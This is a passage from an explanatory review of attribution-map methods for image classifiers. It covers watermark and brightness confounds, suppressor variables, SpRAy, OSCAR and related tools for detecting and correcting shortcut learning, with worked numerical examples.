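| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks used the watermark, and we can estimate how much. Let $a$ be the share of pairs that they rank correctly when only the dog has the watermark, and $b$ the share when only the cat has it. If the watermark makes no difference when both pictures have it, the share for all other pairs is 0.863. Weighting each kind of pair by how often it occurs in the two test sets gives

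$$0.32\cdot0.863+0.64\,a+0.04\,b=0.923$$
$$0.50\cdot0.863+0.25\,a+0.25\,b=0.790$$

The solution is $a\approx0.98$ and $b\approx0.45$, so when only the cat had the watermark, the networks rated the cat as more dog-like than the dog more than half the time. A good attribution method should give the watermark much more weight for these networks than for the balanced ones, which performed nearly the same on all three test sets.

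### How much weight the watermark received

The researchers made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They used DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP), LRP-ε, and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. For comparison, they also used a Laplace edge filter and the brightness of the picture itself. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark, divides the average absolute score on the watermark's pixels, $W$, by the average over all $D$ pixels:

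$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice as much attribution as the average pixel. These are the averages for cat pictures with a watermark in a fixed position:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
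| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Picture brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24 for all five attribution methods. A watermark in a random position gave similar results. The missing watermark didn't stand out in the maps of the confounded networks either, although for them its absence was evidence for "cat".

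The researchers considered four reasons why maps might highlight the watermark: it is informative, the network uses it to cancel a disturbance, it is new to the network, or it is salient, meaning that it stands out in the picture. They concluded that salience matters most. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

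The second figure understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without the watermark. Clean pictures score about 1 for either kind of network, so they add variation that training can't explain. If we use only the watermarked cat pictures and infer the variation from the published standard errors, whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 10 to 20 per cent of it for four of the methods and less than 1 per cent for DeconvNet. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network learned, but a score of 1.8 could come from a network that relies on the watermark, from one that doesn't, or from an edge filter.

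The last column is weaker evidence for salience than it seems. The watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without watermarks, but it also affected their output. Their AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 on the balanced test and 0.847 on the confounded one. The drop was larger on the confounded test, where most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the unfamiliar pattern probably pushed the answer towards "cat". If so, a faithful map should mark it. A more direct test would compare each picture's logit with and without the watermark, then check whether the attribution follows the difference.

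### Turning the brightness scale upside down

The watermark is bright and has many sharp edges. To find out which matters, the researchers repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them equally well, but some of the maps changed a lot. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without the watermark, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. DeconvNet and the αβ rule still gave the watermarked area more.

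We would expect this of methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from a zero baseline. A white logo encoded as numbers near 0 gets low scores for the same reason as the black ball in the SmoothGrad example. With these methods, a pixel's score depends partly on how high its number is in the file, which has little to do with how the picture looks to a person.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version reached an AUROC of 0.968 on similar data but only 0.643 when brightness no longer depended on the class, so they had relied on it heavily. Yet four of the five methods gave the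 lightness channel more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, DeconvNet, gave lightness slightly more attribution in both dark and bright pictures, but only for the confounded networks, as a good method should here.

The choice of methods limits the study's conclusion. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all multiply by the input, and DeconvNet and the αβ rule had already been largely insensitive to the last layers in other experiments. The study included neither the plain gradient nor Grad-CAM, whose attribution to a pasted dog had closely followed the dog's usefulness in Yang and Kim's experiment. Its networks were also convolutional, whereas the classifier that relied on the horse tag was a Fisher vector model. Editing the photographs still proved that this classifier used the tag, but the 2026 results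 undermine inferring a shortcut from a bright tag in a heatmap alone.

### A variable that only cancels noise

*Feature salience* judges maps by the statistical association property, which Wilming, one of the researchers, and colleagues proposed in 2022. An attribution method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label:

$$\text{importance of }x_i\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\;x_i\text{ and }y\text{ are statistically dependent}$$

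Under the condition, a feature associated with the label can receive no importance, since a model may ignore it. A suppressor must receive none, because it has no association with the label, even though it helps a model by cancelling noise in another variable.

The second input in the PatternAttribution example, which contained only the disturbance, is a suppressor. Let the signal there be the label $y$, so that a model sees $x_1=y+d$ and $x_2=d$, and let $y$ and $d$ each be 1 or −1, independently of each other. We can picture $x_1$ as a pixel where a translucent watermark covers the animal, and $x_2$ as a pixel where it covers an empty background. The four cases are equally likely:

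| Label $y$ | Disturbance $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

With $x_1$ alone, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, because $x_1=0$ occurs equally often with both labels. The linear model $f=x_1-x_2$ is always right. It needs the weight of −1 on $x_2$, even though $x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than guessing.

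In the second row, gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of $0\cdot1=0$ and $x_2$ a score of $(-1)\cdot(-1)=1$, so the suppressor gets credit for the entire output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result. This attribution is an error under the statistical association property, but it correctly describes the model's arithmetic, because changing $x_2$ from −1 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A map that marks $x_2$ would also score well on an occlusion test.

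### What the model uses or what predicts the label

The disagreement is about what a map is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues define LRP as a way to divide a model's output among its inputs, so that the scores add up to $f(x)$. By that definition, a suppressor should get its share. *Feature salience* considers a user who wants to find shortcuts. If she sees a watermark in the map of a balanced network and changes the network to ignore it, she may remove a useful step and make the network less accurate.

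This is a fair warning about how people read maps, but it doesn't follow that a map should leave suppressors out. A model that depends on one can also fail in a new setting. In the example, if the disturbance in $x_1$ starts to vary independently of $x_2$, the model $x_1-x_2$ is right only 75 per cent of the time. An engineer would want to know about that dependence, and *Feature salience* acknowledges that changes in a suppressor can harm a model.

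The property also depends on looking at features one at a time. Although $x_2$ is useless alone, it determines the label once we know $x_1=0$. If a label depends on whether two features have the same sign, the two together determine it even though neither may be associated with it alone. A method that applied the property to each feature separately would have to give both a score of zero.

An experimenter can check whether a feature predicts the label by counting, without an attribution map. In the watermark data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark. Whether a model uses the feature is a separate question, which can be tested by adding or removing the feature. The researchers in the horse case did both. In the watermark experiments, the maps were disappointing for either purpose, because those of the confounded and balanced networks differed only modestly,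 even though the confounded networks depended on the watermark far more.

### Letters and boxes under a known rule

When the pictures are real photographs of cats and dogs, we don't know how a network combines the watermark with the animal. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) avoided this problem by using pictures simple enough that they could fix the network's rule in advance. Each picture was 64 by 64 pixels and black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small one of 4 by 4. The letter could be A, B or missing, and each box could be present or missing, which gave twelve kinds of picture.

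Kim and colleagues labelled the pictures according to seven rules. Two were simple, with the label depending only on the large box or only on the letter. The other five were complex. For example, one required both boxes, and in another the large box decided the label if the small box was present, and the letter decided it otherwise. The trained networks classified at least 90 per cent of new pictures of each kind correctly. The researchers could compare kinds of picture that differed in one object to check that the networks followed the rule and to work out which objects a map should mark.

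The main measure was the share of a map's total attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and a share above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not. Even the better methods moved some attribution to irrelevant objects whenever these were in the picture. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every kind of picture under both simple rules.

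All the methods did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only LRP-ε succeeded for every kind of picture, and only under the rule that required both boxes. Integrated Gradients marked nearly every object under every rule. In one picture, the large box looked the most important even for the network that used only the letter. A user who didn't already know the rule couldn't have worked it out from these maps. AlexNet and VGG-16 gave similar results.

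The black background probably helped the methods that multiply by the input, because they give black pixels a score of zero and all their attribution falls on the objects. The four methods that failed the simple rules don't multiply by the input, and any attribution they gave to the background counted against them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score fell far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. The ranking on black backgrounds is therefore a poor predictor of how the methods perform on photographs.

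The ground-truth masks are also less certain for the complex rules. Under one rule, a picture with the large box but not the small one belonged to class 0, and the mask covered only the large box. But the label was 0 because the small box was missing, and an attribution map has no obvious place to show an absence. Most methods did particularly badly on such pictures that also contained the letter B, which had no effect on the label. Marking the letter was a mistake, but a low score for the large box is harder to interpret.

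Still, the simple rules provide some evidence against the strongest reading of the salience study. All the objects were equally white, yet several methods gave more than half of their attribution to the one that determined the label. What a network has learned can therefore influence a map considerably when the picture contains little besides the objects.

### Hiding a concept instead of scoring pixels

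The horse tag was confirmed by removing it and watching the output. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, turn this kind of check into an attribution method for concepts such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". For each concept that a user names, a vision-language model (a model that compares pictures with text) finds 50 matching images and the patches where the concept appears. The method hides those patches, for example by blurring them or filling them with black. If $\tilde x_i$ is the picture $x_i$ with the concept hidden and $M$ the classifier's probability for a class, the concept's score is

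$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(M(x_i)-M(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

with $K=50$, which they then divide by the standard deviation of the differences.

To test the method, Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block to training pictures, with a different colour for each class. They varied the share of marked pictures from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and trained a separate classifier for each share, both on the face dataset CelebA and on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. As the share rises, a classifier can rely more on the block and less on faces or objects, so the average attribution to real concepts should fall along with accuracy on unmarked pictures.

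They compared *Hide and Seek* with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs), which imitate a classifier with a simpler model that uses only named concepts. A correlation near 1 means that attribution to real concepts fell as expected:

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| *Hide and Seek* | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
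| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The paper describes the calculation inconsistently. The main text describes a correlation with accuracy on clean pictures at four shares of marked pictures, but the table's caption refers to eleven shares and the gap between clean and marked accuracy.

*Hide and Seek* also does well almost by definition. It measures how much a classifier's output changes when someone's smile is hidden, and the output will change less if the classifier relies on a coloured block instead. This is a reason to trust such interventions more than a pixel map, but it makes the experiment an easy test for the method.

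The experiment also differs from the usual watermark test in that it measures whether attribution to real concepts falls, not whether the method finds the block. The method could identify the block only if a user named it as a concept, as with TCAV. Tokas and colleagues note that the method can't score concepts without a location, such as lighting, because it works by hiding regions. It would therefore miss the brightness shortcut that the animal and vehicle networks learned.

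## Combining maps over a whole dataset to find shortcuts

An engineer who looks at one attribution map at a time can miss a shortcut because few pictures contain it. If a fifth of the photographs have a tag, as in the horse case, there is an 11 per cent chance that ten random pictures include no tag ($0.8^{10}\approx0.11$). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the map of a picture without the shortcut may look sensible, so the engineer would have to inspect many maps before ruling a shortcut out.

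Several methods combine the attribution maps of a whole dataset. This makes rare patterns easier to spot and averages out random noise, but it can't remove an error that the attribution method repeats in every map.

### Grouping similar maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in the same 2019 paper as the horse tag. They compute an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrink it to 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. They then link each map to its $k$ most similar maps, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. If $W$ is the matrix of links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total, the next step is to compute the eigenvalues of

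$$L=D-W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters. For example, if two maps mark the horse and two mark a corner, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. Real clusters are rarely completely separate. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second still indicates two clusters. A standard clustering program then sorts the maps into groups, and a person looks at each group to work out what its maps have in common.

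For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups of attribution maps for horse photographs. One group marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one main group, so the attribution maps added information.

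SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horse pictures. The network needed square inputs, so software padded the edges of each photograph. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted it. The researchers had already inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. They confirmed that the padding mattered by changing it, which strongly changed the network's output.

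*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) presents a later version of the method, which plots the maps on a plane using coordinates from the eigenvectors of $L$ so that a person can look for groups directly. In both versions, a person has to recognize a suspicious group, and neither version tests whether the pattern in that group comes from a shortcut.

### Comparing three models block by block

OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, adds such a test for a shortcut that the user already suspects. It requires three models:

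- The test model is the one under audit. In one experiment it classified celebrity faces as blond or not blond, after training on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women.
- The baseline model learns the same task from data in which hair colour and gender are roughly independent. It shows which areas a model uses when gender is of little help.
- The attribute model learns to predict gender from the same balanced pictures. It shows where gender is visible.

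If the test model uses gender as a shortcut, its maps should differ from the baseline model's maps in the direction of the attribute model's.

To measure this, the researchers divide every picture into blocks, average the attribution in each block and rank the blocks, with 1 having the most attribution. They then take each block's median rank over all test pictures, which gives one profile per model. Because the profile uses only ranks, a map's overall brightness doesn't affect it, which avoids one of the main problems with SSIM.

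Next, they use linear regression to predict the profiles of the test model and the attribute model from the baseline profile. The leftovers, or residuals, are $e^T$ and $e^A$, and the partial correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_r e^T_r e^A_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r (e^T_r)^2\,\sum_r (e^A_r)^2}}$$

Suppose that a portrait has only four blocks:

| Block | Baseline rank | Attribute rank | Test rank | $e^A$ | $e^T$ | Product | Share of total |
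|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 24% |
| Eyes | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.52 | 14% |
| Chin | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.6 | 1.12 | 31% |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 30% |

The products add up to 3.6, and the partial correlation is $3.6/\sqrt{4.8\times4.2}=0.80$. The test model gives less weight to the hair than the baseline does, and more to the chin and eyes, which the attribute model uses to identify gender.

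A permutation test estimates how often such a value would arise by chance. Achara and colleagues shuffle the blocks 10,000 times and recompute the correlation each time. Real applications use far more than four blocks, but with four we can try all 24 orders of the test model's ranks. Two orders leave no residual because they match the baseline or exactly reverse it. Of the other 22, ten give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.80, so this result would not be evidence of a shortcut.

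The products also give a map of where the agreement comes from, but a bright block on this map does not always mark a place where the model found the shortcut. The last column shows that more than half of the total comes from the hair and the background, which both models use *less* than the baseline profile predicts.

### What OSCAR found in faces and scans

Achara and colleagues ran the same experiment on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and on brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The suspected shortcut in both was the patient's sex. They used Grad-CAM maps and tried several ways of dividing the two-dimensional images into regions. For the brain scans, they used 95 regions from an anatomical atlas.

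| Data | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Brain scans | 0.89 | not tested |

The permutation test probably makes these results look more certain than they are. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 values before software enlarges it, so neighbouring blocks have similar ranks. Shuffling the blocks one by one destroys this smoothness, and irregular patterns are less likely than smooth ones to correlate highly by chance. Shifting a whole profile sideways would be a fairer comparison.

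Retraining the test model with more of the rare combinations gives better evidence. As their number rose from 25 to 2,000 per group, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. Achara and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the gender cues are confined to particular parts of the face. The negative values may also be partly due to chance, because a test model trained on nearly balanced data differs from the baseline mostly through randomness in training, and two smooth residual maps can easily correlate in either direction.

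The fall is still informative, because the score from a common alternative hardly changed. The alternative is to train a simple classifier to predict gender from the network's last features. On the faces, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.982 for the most biased ResNet-50 and 0.972 for the balanced one. Both networks contained information about gender, but only the biased one seems to have relied on it heavily.

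The researchers also used the maps to change the test model's behaviour. They weakened the features at positions that agreed with the attribute model and strengthened those that agreed with the baseline. For ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair and gender rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged only 21.1 per cent, so the method had located something that affected the model's predictions. On chest X-rays the method barely helped, as accuracy rose from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent for ResNet-50 and fell slightly for Inception v3.

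Before using OSCAR, someone has to name the attribute, label it in every picture and find enough rare cases to train a balanced baseline. The pictures must also line up, so that each block shows the same part of the face or body in every picture. An engineer with labels for all four groups could already detect the problem from the accuracy of 20.8 per cent in the worst group. OSCAR adds an indication of where in the picture the shortcut lies, but it wouldn't have led her to a hospital tag that she didn't suspect.

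### Shortcuts that move around the picture

A median over all pictures can hide a shortcut that appears in different places. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore keep OSCAR's calculation separate for each picture. For each one, they map the blocks where the test model agrees with the attribute model and the blocks where it agrees with the baseline. They join the two maps and group the pictures with K-means, which puts each picture in one group, or with non-negative matrix factorization, which lets a picture belong partly to several.

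On five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays, skin lesions and birds on land or water backgrounds, the paper reports several groups of pictures with different spatial patterns and error rates. A risk score based on group membership picked out sets of pictures that contained a large share of the model's errors. In most cases the group maps were also the best guide for altering the model's features. The paper acknowledges that blocks both models use less than expected also get positive scores, as in the hair and background example.

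This method needs the same attribute labels and extra models as OSCAR. It also groups maps by position, so a watermark that can appear in any corner might well end up in four groups. SpRAy has the same limitation. For example, it grouped tags in upright photographs separately from tags in wide ones.

Segment Attribution Tables avoid this by sorting attribution by the name of an area rather than its position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation model to outline parts such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark" in every picture. If $M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$ and $A_p$ the attribution of pixel $p$, the segment's score is

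$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i}A_p$$

They take the absolute value after averaging, so a segment whose pixels push the output in different directions scores low.

Two ways of combining the scores, relative and absolute aggregation, can give opposite rankings. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures have a watermark with an average score of 0.05, and all 100 have grass with a score of 0.02. Relative aggregation averages only over the pictures that contain a segment, so the watermark ranks first. Absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero, which lowers the watermark's score to 0.01 and puts it behind the grass. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare shortcuts.

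Hinns and Martens tried this on pictures of horses and zebras, after adding a watermark to a random corner of the zebra pictures. In the relative table, the watermark scored 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the watermark, since even an edge filter would highlight it.

Comparing two models is more informative. Hinns and Martens trained one network on pictures in which each human action had a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on a less biased mixture. For all three actions they show, attribution to the person was higher in the less biased network, and attribution to the rock or water was generally lower.

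The tables cover only features that have been named. For pictures of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, the researchers asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts of each class and edited the lists by hand. A hospital tag would not appear in such a table unless a person or the segmentation model had included it.

Averaging also preserves any systematic error in the attribution method. The maps for these three classes were made with Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose results depend little on a network's last layers. The table ranks a chihuahua's eyes highest, but a table computed from the same pictures for the "fire engine" logit might well have ranked them highest too.

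### A patch that is missing from the picture

Sometimes an error comes from the training pictures rather than the test picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows.

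The Grad-CAM map of one such mistake mainly marked the sheep. The network classified the picture as "cow" because the square was missing. A map of the test picture can hardly show a missing square, so this result doesn't mean that Grad-CAM failed.

Bacha and George instead looked for the cause in the training data. For each picture, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, which shows how training on that picture would change the network. They then compared a training picture $x$ with the test picture $x^*$:

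$$S(x,x^*)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x),\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x^*)\big)$$

If $S$ is high, a training step on $x$ should also reduce the error on $x^*$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of $x$ gives an attribution map of the *training* picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and their maps mostly marked the square.

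Finding those pictures is unremarkable, because the square was on the sheep used for training. The maps are more useful, although a method that reacts to anything conspicuous would also highlight a red square. That explanation is less likely because, in a further experiment, as Bacha and George put the square on a larger share of the sheep, the network misclassified more sheep without it and the maps gave the square more weight.

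They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only some pixels of a training picture, replacing the rest with the dataset's average and training for one more step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the 20 per cent of pixels that the map ranked highest, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent.

The method requires access to the training data, which users of a finished network often don't have. Nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand, but someone still has to recognize that the square is a shortcut.

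### Detection and correction with few examples

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find shortcuts well enough to correct them. They used artificial squares, two variants of the face dataset, tissue samples from two hospitals and pictures of ovarian follicles. Each dataset had two training versions, except the follicles, which had one, for a total of nine. Each version had only 1,000 pictures, including 200 for validation, and a rare combination of class and shortcut appeared in just ten pictures.

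Many correction methods need labels for which pictures contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy. They succeeded for five of the nine training sets. The labels were almost perfect when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a square, but SpRAy gave no usable labels when the shortcut was gender.

SpRAy had mixed results on a set of smiling and unsmiling faces that all had a watermark, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. It put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20 per cent) belonged there. The data contained ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, so the group included most of them. It is a poor basis for correction, but an engineer who looked through it might still have noticed the watermark.

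Automatic clustering almost never separated the groups, so even to get the usable labels, Delzer and Bender had to draw boundaries by hand on plots of the maps. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could repeat the result. Some clusters also reflected patterns that nobody had planted, such as a black bar on some tissue images or the background colour behind a face. These may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels for them and couldn't check.

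They then compared five correction methods. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss. P-ClArC removes the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the shortcut, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters pictures until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether each picture's class has really changed, and if it hasn't, CFKD adds the picture to the training data.

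These are the accuracies, with all four groups counted equally, averaged over the five training sets that had usable SpRAy labels:

| Method | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

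(The paper's text lists one of the five, the symmetric version of the smiling faces, as left out, but its tables include results for it.)

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explainable AI generally did better than the other two, but this does not show that attribution maps succeeded. With true labels, none of the five methods uses an attribution map, and CFKD never does. Only the results in the last column depend on maps, because SpRAy supplies the labels, and they cover only the cases in which SpRAy worked. Even among these, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels reduced accuracy on the follicles from 72.5 to 68.8 per cent.

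The comparison also favours CFKD somewhat, because it used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert. Deep Feature Reweighting had to reuse pictures that the network being corrected had mostly memorized. For most of the training sets, the researchers chose settings using only two validation pictures from each rare group, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.
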